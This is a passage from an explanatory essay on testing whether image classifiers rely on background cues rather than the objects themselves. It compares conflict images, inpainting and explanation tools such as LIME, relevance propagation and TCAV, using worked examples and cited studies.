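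Less is known about the surroundings of ImageNet's zebras. *Best of both worlds* (2021) used the category to study explanations of a classifier. Its instructions to participants contrast an obvious zebra on the savannah with distant zebras and pictures containing several species. The classifier correctly labelled 92% of a sample of the zebra photographs, compared with 77.9% for ImageNet as a whole. The study doesn't report how many of the zebras were on grassland, in zoos or near water.

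Suppose that 61.6% of salmon photographs and 6.3% of zebra photographs contain a person, borrowing the figures for the five fish and for mammals. A classifier that labelled every photograph with a person "salmon" and every other photograph "zebra" would be right about 78% of the time without using water, stripes or fins. Putting the zebras in a river would not change its labels, so an experimenter who changed only the water would wrongly conclude that it recognised the animals.

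### Taking the seals out

Another approach is to remove the animal and leave everything else. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, using a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. A detector draws a box around each animal instead of giving one label to the whole picture. This one found seals with enough confidence in 44 of the 76 test photographs. When the researchers used an image generator to replace those seals with realistic ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44.

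They also did the reverse, pasting the original seals from each of the 44 photographs onto 15 generated backgrounds to make 660 pictures. Detections disappeared in only 42 of them, or 6.4%. Since detections usually disappear when the seals are removed but not when the ice is replaced, the two results together are better evidence than either alone that the detector depends mainly on what lies inside the seal's outline.

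A detector can depend on that region without recognising a seal. The researchers also had the image generator replace the seals with boats. In the 20 results that looked convincing, the detector labelled half of the boats as seals. It seems to accept some shapes and textures that boats and seals share. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of a different detector, found that that detector sometimes mistook patches of black ice for seals. Detecting dark, smooth things of roughly the right size would not satisfy someone who wants a classifier to recognise the animal itself.

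The result may not transfer to a zebra and salmon classifier. People had marked the position of every seal in the training pictures, and the detector had to learn to find those positions. Ice surrounds the seals but also fills the rest of the picture, so it does little to help the detector decide where to draw the box. The zebra and salmon classifier receives one label for each whole picture, and the label doesn't indicate which part of the picture it describes.

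### Whether conflict images measure oddness

A classifier that labels a zebra pasted into a river as a salmon may have given more weight to the water than to the stripes, but the picture is also strange. The zebra's outline may be rough, the light may come from the wrong side, and the hooves may rest on the water. A classifier that has never received such a picture might mislabel it for reasons unrelated to the river. In that case, the conflict image measures the effect of a strange picture rather than the classifier's reliance on habitat. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, covering the seals with a plain mask removed the detection in 97.33% of cases, covering them with noise did so in 80%, and blurring them did so in 21.33%. They warn that such edits can mix the effect of removing evidence with the effect of producing an unnatural picture.

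Having only two labels makes the problem worse, because every misclassified zebra becomes a salmon whatever the cause of the mistake. Errors are more informative with nine labels, because they should be spread over several classes if the pictures are merely confusing. Xiao and colleagues instead found many backgrounds that made the classifier favour the class the background came from, although the researchers had searched for the most misleading backgrounds.

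The detector missed 31.8% of seals on beaches and 18.2% of those on rocky ground, but hardly any in offices, cities or deserts. Strange backgrounds alone do not explain this pattern, because an office is a much stranger place for a seal than a beach. A simple preference for the usual habitat does not explain it either. The researchers suggest that sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the seals' features.

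Some researchers avoid cutting and pasting altogether. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* uses ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, including zebras, which it groups with horses. It adds random noise either to the object or to the background and compares the damage. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and a the mean of the two, then

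relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

A classifier that scores 90% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has a value of 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. A negative value would mean that noise on the background did more harm. The division adjusts for classifiers that handle both kinds of noise very well or very badly, which leaves little room for a difference between the two scores. Noise also makes images look unnatural, but it does so in both versions. A larger region receives more noise in total, so the researchers repeated the test with the total held equal and found nearly the same trends.

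Tests on unedited photographs are the most direct reply to the objection that the test images are odd, because editing cannot have caused the errors. Neuhaus and colleagues searched the web for real pictures that showed a suspected spurious feature without the object it usually accompanies. Bird feeders appear in many of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". The researchers identified 322 such features in 233 categories.

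Pictures of empty bird feeders are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because the classifiers must assign one of 1,000 labels, and for some of these pictures none may be right. An empty river would present the same problem to a classifier whose only labels are "zebra" and "salmon". Photographs of *bees* on a feeder are better evidence, because "bee" was an available label and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird". The researchers also selected pictures that strongly displayed the suspected feature, so their results show that the mistake happens in ordinary photographs, but not how often.

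Natural photographs avoid the flaws that editing can introduce, but a real zebra in a river may be wet, far away or half hidden, so more than the background has changed. The two kinds of picture are most useful together. An experimenter could collect real photographs of clearly visible zebras in rivers, and paste other zebras both into rivers and onto unfamiliar grassland. A classifier that failed on the real and pasted river pictures, but not on the pasted grassland pictures, would very probably be relying on water. If it failed on both kinds of pasted picture but got the real river pictures right, the editing would be the more likely cause.

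## The view that explanation tools reveal the cue

Pasting zebras into rivers tests only a cue the experimenter has already thought of, and nobody can test every property a photograph might have. Explanation tools instead take a classifier's answer to an ordinary photograph and estimate how much each part of the picture, or each named concept, contributed to it. A person then uses these estimates to judge whether the classifier is using the animal or its surroundings.

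Supporters of this approach can point to successes, including the discovery of cues that nobody had suspected. Most of these successes come from three families of tool, which are easiest to compare on a single photograph of a zebra standing in a river.

### Hiding parts of the picture

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internal activity.

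1. LIME divides the photograph into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies with different segments greyed out and records the classifier's score for each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores: a constant, plus a fixed amount for each visible segment. Only a few segments may have an amount other than zero.
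5. It displays the segments that count most towards the answer.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original photograph, z a copy, f the classifier's score, g the simple formula's prediction, and D the distance between copy and original. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly the weights shrink.

Suppose the photograph has only two segments, the zebra and the river, and each classifier treats a greyed-out river as no water. The score is 1 if the classifier answers "zebra" and 0 if it answers "salmon".

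| Copy | Habitat rule | Anatomy rule | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| River hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fit gives the river −1 and the zebra 0 for the habitat rule, and the river 0 and the zebra +1 for the anatomy rule, which is exactly right in both cases.

The combined classifier is harder to explain, because the river matters only when the zebra is hidden, and a simple sum can't express that. If all four copies count equally, the fit gives the zebra +0.5 and the river −0.5, although hiding the river alone changes nothing. If hiding one segment cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, and hiding both cuts it to a sixteenth, the fit gives +0.8 and −0.2. The explanation therefore depends partly on σ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple formula may not fit a complicated classifier even for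 copies close to the original picture, and that no choice of segments could explain a classifier that labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tint.

They also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read directly, which sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative using at most ten words from any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used.

### Passing the score back to the pixels

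Layer-wise relevance propagation does need access to the inside of the classifier. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the final score and divide it among the units in the layer below, according to how much each one contributed. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the pixels. In its basic form, the share that unit k passes down to unit i is

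R(i ← k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where R(k) is the relevance that unit k has received, aᵢ is the activity of unit i, and wᵢₖ is the strength of the connection between them. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the classifier's score.

Suppose the zebra in the river gets a zebra score of 6, with 8 from a unit that responds to stripes and −2 from a unit that responds to water. The stripe unit gets three quarters of its input from the neck and one quarter from the legs, so the neck gets +6, the legs get +2, and the river gets −2. The heat map shows the neck as the strongest evidence for "zebra" and the river as evidence against it.

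Keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give an example of a division that adds up correctly but gives every pixel the same sign as the answer, so that even the river would count in favour of "zebra". They define the method by a set of conditions that several formulas can meet, and these formulas can produce different maps for the same answer. Relevance propagation also never changes the photograph, so a bright river in the map only suggests that replacing the river would change the score. Testing this requires replacing the river and running the classifier again.

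### Measuring a named concept

Both of these tools mark regions of an image. A bright patch on a zebra's neck could mean that the classifier responds to stripes, to black and white, or to the outline of a mane. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets the user name the concept to test.

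1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the tool records its activity at one layer.
3. A simple linear model learns to separate the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph, the tool calculates how the zebra score h would change if the activity moved a tiny step in that direction: S = ∇h · v.
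5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

In a layer with only two units, the zebra score might rise by 2 when the first unit's activity increases by 1, and fall by 1 when the second unit's activity increases by 1. If the stripe direction is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a small step in the stripe direction would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 450 of 500 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S for each photograph, so 0.9 could come from large effects or tiny ones.

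The third step, a concept probe, shows only that the network encodes stripes. The fourth step comes closer to measuring reliance because it tests whether the network's answer is sensitive to that direction. Even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, this check removed dots, which had scored misleadingly high for "zebra". Among the concepts that passed, stripes always mattered most for "zebra". Using only 30 pictures of each concept, Kim and colleagues also found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. Arms are a cue for dumbbells in roughly the same way that anglers' fingers are a cue for tench.

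Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they could check its results. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. To estimate what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. The networks relied more on the picture than the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers the balance depended on how often the captions had been correct. TCAV scores followed both patterns closely, whereas fifty online workers who judged from heat maps were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

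*Best of both worlds* found that TCAV can still give a significant score to a concept that the network does not use. It proposes a modified method that also scores each photograph. In one version, the score compares the network's output before and after subtracting some of the concept from its internal activity. This resembles the test for reliance, except that the experimenter edits the activity instead of the picture.

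### Wolves and huskies

The most famous demonstration of LIME involved a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The experimenters arranged this deliberately, but other researchers often cite it as an accidental failure. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, mention it as another case of a model learning an artefact, without saying that it was arranged. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, list it as a known shortcut and also swap the animals, saying that snow was used to recognise huskies when it actually made the classifier answer "wolf".

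Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people could tell it was bad. They hand-picked 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing image network. On 60 more images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

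Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning each saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

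Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. These are large changes, but nearly half of the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The students never judged a good classifier, so we don't know whether the explanations would have led them to trust one.

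### Choosing between equally accurate classifiers

The zebra problem is harder than this because the habitat rule and the anatomy rule have the same score, and someone has to choose between them. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated such a choice by adding ten artificial features to product review data. In the training and validation sets, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test set, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class.

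They then trained pairs of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user saw explanations for a few validation reviews and marked any artificial features in those explanations as untrustworthy. The user then estimated how many of each forest's answers depended on the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest most reliably with LIME when a selection procedure picked reviews whose explanations covered different features.

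This is direct evidence that explanations can tell classifiers apart when validation accuracy can't. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight. In the zebra example, the equivalent would be a user who already knows that water is a bad cue and only has to find out which classifier depends on it. Each artificial feature was also a much weaker cue than water, favouring one class by 2 to 1 rather than 49 to 1.

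A test with real people used messages from old internet discussion groups about Christianity and atheism, which contained cues that nobody had planted. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier trained on the original messages scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the websites. A developer who looked only at the usual test would choose the first classifier, even though it did worse on the websites.

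Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations of both classifiers and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers did well with every kind of explanation tested, and best with LIME and the selection procedure. They were not experts in machine learning, but no expertise is needed to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. It is harder to tell whether a classifier is making a mistake when an explanation highlights a patch of river next to a salmon.

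### The horses with a source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a cue by accident in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. They examined two systems. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture statistically. The other was a deep network, which its developers had first trained on ImageNet. On horses, their average precision was almost the same, at 80.45% and 81.60%. (Average precision measures how well a system ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't.)

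Relevance propagation produced very different heat maps for the deep network and the older classifier. The deep network's maps were brightest on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the older classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text credited the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of source tag.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. Only the tag changed, so these results meet the definition of reliance. They do not show how often the tag decides the answer, and the older classifier must have had other cues too, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag.

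Its boat example is closer to the salmon example. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. Where a boat or a person blocked the water, the heat map often marked that area as evidence *against* "boat". The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". A salmon classifier that relied on water in the same way might be less confident when the fish filled the frame.

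To compare the two systems on every category, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around each object. They divided the average positive relevance outside the boxes by the average inside:

μ = average relevance outside / average relevance inside

A value above 1 means a typical background pixel counts for more than a typical object pixel. The older classifier generally had higher values than the deep network, and its values were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes. The deep network's values were low except for indoor furniture, probably because chairs, sofas and tables often appear together.

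### From single photographs to whole collections

Studying thousands of heat maps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find recurring patterns. It shrinks the heat maps to the same size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. It then calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where W is the matrix of links and D is the diagonal matrix of the number of links each map has. Four separate groups of maps would produce exactly four eigenvalues of zero. Real groups overlap, so the researchers look for a few values near zero followed by a jump. They then inspect the groups to work out what the maps in each have in common.

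SpRAy produced four groups for the older classifier's horses. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two centred on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. SpRAy split this single cue into two groups because it compares positions.

The method also found a cue in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its heat maps themselves. The network took square pictures, so they had padded the edges of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. This is the best evidence here that an explanation tool can find a cue nobody is looking for, and it came from the same network whose heat maps for horses had looked sensible.

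#### Counting what changes the answer

Hinns and Martens avoid the dependence on position by naming each region. One program divides the photographs into labelled segments, such as "rock" or "grass". Another blurs each segment in turn or fills it with something else, and the classifier labels the edited picture. A counterfactual frequency table then lists how often editing each kind of segment changed the answer. The table therefore counts real changes in the classifier's answer, although unnatural edits may have caused some of them.

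The first test used a classifier trained on pictures of six activities, and all the training pictures of climbing showed outdoor rock walls. The classifier scored 99.43% on the training pictures but 21.41% on test pictures with different surroundings. Rock accounted for 46.2% of the edits that changed the answer from "climbing", followed by trees at 11.7%. A developer could have seen from these percentages that the classifier might be relying on rock, before anyone collected the test pictures.

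An image generator replaced the water with grass in ImageNet's pictures of rowing boats. A standard ResNet-50's answer changed for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments. The generator sometimes also altered the faces of people in the boats or put text on the grass, so replacing the water did not cause all of these changes.

For their last test, they trained a classifier to separate ImageNet's zebras from its horses, after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures. It reached about 95% accuracy. The table below gives two ways of counting the edits that changed its prediction.

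| Segment | Changed the answer, share of all pictures | Changed the answer, share of cases where the segment was found |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | below 15% |
| Horse | 2.9% | below 15% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | below 1% or not listed | 23.8% |

The first count puts the watermark well below trees and grass, because few pictures had one. The second puts it at the top, but only just ahead of banners, with rock at 21.7% and sand at 21.2%. Someone who didn't know about the watermark would have had little reason to single it out. Hinns and Martens also had to prompt the segmentation program with the word "watermark", because their general-purpose program had no such label. (It also often labelled zebras as horses, so the "horse" row probably includes both animals.)

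#### Comparing heat maps with the right answer

Another way to use many heat maps is to mark where the classifier *should* find its evidence. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, compare each heat map with a region that people consider relevant, then average over the whole collection. One of their measures divides the area shared by the two regions by the total area they cover:

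IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

where H is the human region and S is the bright part of the heat map. If a zebra covers 300 pixels, the bright part covers 200, and they share 100, the result is 100/400, or 0.25. A second measure, the pointing game, only asks whether the single brightest point lies inside the human region.

Bang and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the top left corner. The square's colour matched the digit in one network's training images and was random in the other's. Both networks scored above 98% on test images with matching colours. The explanation's brightest point lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours, compared with 4.8% for the network trained with matching colours. When the test colours were random, the accuracy of the network trained with matching colours fell from 99.6% to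 46.1%, which confirmed that it relied on the square.

A similar test used photographs of faces. The researchers trained one network on data in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually were not. It detected smiles with 93.6% accuracy on test pictures with a similar bias, but the brightest point in its explanation was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced data, the brightest point was on the mouth in only 26.3% of pictures. A point elsewhere did not always mean a bad cue, because cheeks and eyes also show that someone is smiling.

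This method requires someone to mark the right region, such as the outline of the zebra, but not to guess the wrong cue. A low score would then suggest that the evidence lay outside the outline, but wouldn't show whether it was in the grass or the sky. The method can't detect a bad cue inside the outline, as Bang and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a classifier that recognises apples only by their red colour. They also measured 195 ImageNet classifiers and found that the scores depended heavily on the kind of heat map and the design of the network. A score of 0.2 therefore means little unless it is compared with scores from similar networks and the same kind of map.

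#### The 2026 audit of shortcut groups

A single average can hide that a classifier uses different shortcuts on different pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares heat maps from three models to address this. For bird photographs, these are the classifier under audit, a reference classifier trained on birds that appear equally often on land and water, and a model trained to name the background.

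For each photograph, they divide the three heat maps into squares and rank the squares by importance. Call the ranked lists u for the audited classifier, v for the background model and w for the reference. They remove from u and v whatever a straight-line fit on w can predict, then correlate what is left:

shortcut alignment = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w))

A high value means that the audited classifier and the background model emphasise similar places, beyond what the reference classifier explains. Swapping the background model and the reference classifier gives the corresponding measure for the bird. The researchers then group photographs with similar patterns, and a photograph can belong partly to several groups.

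They tested this on five collections, including faces, chest X-rays and their own version of Waterbirds, in which 98% of the birds had matching backgrounds. The groups helped locate errors. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test pictures, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

Hiding the marked regions was less successful for Waterbirds. The researchers covered an eighth of each picture at a time. For a ResNet-50 with 89.1% accuracy, covering the regions linked to the bird lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the regions linked to the background raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background. Covering an eighth of the picture is enough to hide a source tag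 but would leave most of a lake visible.

Changing the network's internal activity worked better. Weakening activity at places linked to the background and strengthening it at places linked to the bird narrowed the gap by 5.4 points for the ResNet-50 and 9.7 points for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points in both. Applying the changes at shuffled locations did not help, so the maps contained useful information about position.

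However, the audit requires someone to already suspect the background and to have enough pictures of every combination of animal and background to train the reference classifier. For Waterbirds, that meant 2,500 pictures of each. The gap between the best and worst combinations was 24 points for the audited ResNet-50 and 3 for the reference. For the vision transformers, the gaps were 42 and 6 points. A developer with thousands of photographs of zebras in water and salmon on land would probably do better to use the reference classifier instead of the audited one.

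### What the successes have in common

| Cue | Place in the picture | Known to the researchers beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | background, especially the bottom | yes, they chose the pictures |
| Source tag on horses | usually the lower left corner | no |
| Padding around aeroplanes | edges | no |
| Rock behind climbers | background | yes, the collection has this bias |
| Watermark on horses | one of the four corners | yes, they added it |
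| Coloured square beside digits | top left corner | yes, they added it |
| Hair colour in smiling faces | hair | yes, they chose the pictures |
| Land or water behind birds | spread over the background | yes, the collection has this bias |

A person could see and name every one of these cues once a tool had pointed to it. In six of the eight cases, the researchers knew the cue in advance. These cases are good for checking whether a tool can detect a known cue, but they are little evidence of how often it would find an unknown one.

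The two real discoveries, the source tag and the padding, were also the easiest to locate. Both were well away from the object and stayed in roughly the same place from picture to picture. Achara and colleagues had more trouble with tissue images from different hospitals, where the cue may lie in the staining, the scanner or the colour settings. These affect the whole image, and weakening the regions that the maps linked to the hospital did not reliably reduce the gap between groups.

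The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers report the cues their tools found, and a cue that every tool missed would not appear in the table. Even the successful cases needed experiments as well as explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about the horses by removing and adding the tag, and about the aeroplanes by changing the padding.

In the salmon photographs, water is an obvious possible cue, but it surrounds the fish and fills much of the picture. An angler's fingers are smaller and less obvious, and they touch the fish, so a coarse heat map could easily merge the fingers with the fish.

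## The view that explanations inherit the confusion

If a heat map highlights an angler's fingers and the salmon as one region, its user still cannot tell which of the two cues the classifier relies on, and is hardly better off than someone who has only the accuracy figure. Some researchers think that explanation tools have this problem in general. The tools usually work on photographs like those the classifier learned from, and if habitat and anatomy nearly always occur together in those photographs, a tool can confuse them too. It may mark a region without identifying which property of that region matters. It may also assign no importance to either of two cues when each alone could produce the answer, or measure one cue and label it as another.

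Some of the critics also developed explanation tools. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who helped introduce LIME, and Been Kim, who helped introduce TCAV, have both co-written studies that found such failures.

### One flank, several cues

Suppose three classifiers all label an image "zebra" because of the animal's flank. One responds to stripes, another to black and white in any arrangement, and the third to the curve of the back and belly. Greying out the flank removes all of these properties at once, so LIME would give the flank the same importance for every classifier. Editing one property at a time would show which property each classifier uses.

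| Edit to the flank | Stripe classifier | Colour classifier | Outline classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey out the whole flank | answer changes | answer changes | answer changes |
| Recolour the stripes brown and cream | same answer | answer changes | same answer |
| Rearrange the black and white into blotches | answer changes | same answer | same answer |
| Straighten the edges of the body | same answer | same answer | answer changes |

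Habitat cues are just as ambiguous. When an explanation highlights a river, the classifier may be responding to water, to the colour blue, or to a smooth area low in the picture. A user could easily have mistaken the blue padding around the aeroplanes for sky.

### When either cue is enough

Let a classifier's salmon score be the larger of two signals:

s = max(w, f)

where w is 1 if the picture contains water and f is 1 if it shows a fish's body. An ordinary photograph of a salmon in a river has w = 1 and f = 1, so the score is 1. Removing the water leaves the score at 1, and so does removing the fish. Only removing both brings it down to 0. A tool that removes one thing at a time would therefore give water and fish an importance of zero, although the score has no other source. The same classifier gives every zebra in a river a full salmon score. A developer who had tested only ordinary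 salmon photographs in this way would have concluded that the water was harmless.

LIME does somewhat better because some of its copies have both segments hidden. If all four copies count equally, it gives water and fish 0.5 each. If each hidden segment cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, they get 0.2 each. The explanation still doesn't show whether either cue is enough alone, because a classifier with the score (w + f)/2 would also get 0.5 and 0.5, even though it gives a zebra in a river only half the salmon score.

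*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) gives a similar calculation with three features and then a real example. Gu and Tresp removed one zebra's head or part of a body from a photograph of two zebras, and recorded the zebra scores of five well-known networks.

| Network | Whole photograph | Head removed | Part of a body removed | Different part removed |
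|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

Each removal changed the score by less than 0.01, and several raised it slightly. Filling the gaps with random noise led to the same conclusion. This is partly because a network's final step squeezes its scores into the range from 0 to 1, so scores near 1 have little room to change. But Gu and Tresp also used the scores from before that step, and the problem remained in some networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet.

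In this photograph one piece of zebra substitutes for another, so the example shows how redundancy hides a cue but not that grassland can substitute for a zebra. A tiger photograph comes closer to showing that. Removing one patch at a time made the grassy habitat look relevant to "tiger", and Gu and Tresp suspect redundancy was the cause. The classifier had so much anatomy to go on that removing part of the tiger barely lowered the score, which made the small drop from removing some grass stand out.

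Their remedy is to show the classifier each patch alone. In the three-feature calculation, where two features are each sufficient and the third is useless, this gives the sufficient features 0.5 each and the useless one 0. With only water and fish, their formula again returns zero for both because it needs a useless feature for comparison, though real photographs have plenty of useless patches. Showing patches alone reveals that water is sufficient, but enlarging a small patch to fill the picture may produce something the classifier has never encountered.

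In practice, either habitat or anatomy can be enough to classify an image. An earlier team tested explanations on images of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label, and held that a correct explanation should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it could be highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone, or both. Marking only the background would be wrong for such a model because it can also use the animal.

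Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) explain in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that when features are correlated, a tool outside the model can divide the importance among them in several ways, at most one of which is the model's own. They propose building the division into the classifier, which would multiply each pixel by a coefficient and add up the results. This makes the coefficients part of the calculation rather than a guess made afterwards. But a network computes the coefficients from the whole picture, so it could raise those on a salmon's body because there is water around it. They recognise this risk and treat independence from context as a separate requirement.

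### A water probe that measures fish

TCAV gives a result for a named cue, which avoids the ambiguity of the flank, but the name comes from the person who chose the example pictures. Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers. The habitat number h is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the anatomy number a is +1 for a fish and −1 for a zebra. The classifier uses only the anatomy number, so its salmon score is s = a.

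Now fit a water probe to typical photographs. Salmon in water sit at (1, 1) and zebras on land at (−1, −1). A probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups points from one to the other:

v = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71)

A small step along v changes the salmon score at the rate

∇s · v = 0 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.71 = 0.71

This is positive for every salmon photograph, so the TCAV score for water is 1, the highest possible. Yet removing the water from a photograph would not change the classifier's output. If we fit the probe to images in which water and animal vary independently, so that all four combinations of h and a occur, the probe points along (1, 0) and the rate is exactly zero.

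In this noise-free example, a single zebra in water is enough to correct the widest-gap probe, but real activity is much noisier. Some researchers instead calculate the concept vector as the difference between the average activity with and without the concept. A few conflict images barely change those averages. In the thousand photographs of the teaching example, this method gives a concept vector of (0.72, 0.69) and a rate of 0.69.

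Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured this failure in skin cancer classifiers. They trained a network on photographs without microscope-lens marks, so it could not have learned to rely on them. They then audited it with several sets of pictures, adding the marks to more and more of the melanomas until the correlation between mark and disease rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The mark's importance under a linear probe also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts, even though the classifier had not changed. Its importance was also substantial under two kinds of concept vector.

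Their own method gave the mark less than 1% in the last two layers. It analyzes all the concepts and the label together, and credits any variation they share to whichever contributes most. For the zebras, this would credit the animal's label with the variation that the water probe had picked up from it. The method needs some photographs of zebras in water or salmon out of it. If every salmon in the audit were in water and every zebra on land, the photographs would give no basis for crediting the label over the water, or the water over the label.

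A probe can even succeed when the network does not encode the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a test in which a probe for a concept the network did not encode was right about half the time when the concept was unrelated to the main task, and more often as the two became more correlated.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes without any examples of their concept. For "horse", they collected pictures without horses that an ordinary probe had wrongly accepted, and used those as the "horse" examples for a new probe. Over 148 concepts, these new probes were 74% accurate on average at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44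 for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet". Some similarity was likely, because the ordinary probe had selected the new probe's examples. But the accuracy figures show that a successful probe may have learned mostly features that accompany its concept.

The importance scores go wrong in the same way. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that, in a constructed dataset where each object had one colour, the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green", and TCAV gave red a misleadingly high score. A water vector could likewise encode "no grass".

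### Planting a cue and checking the heat map

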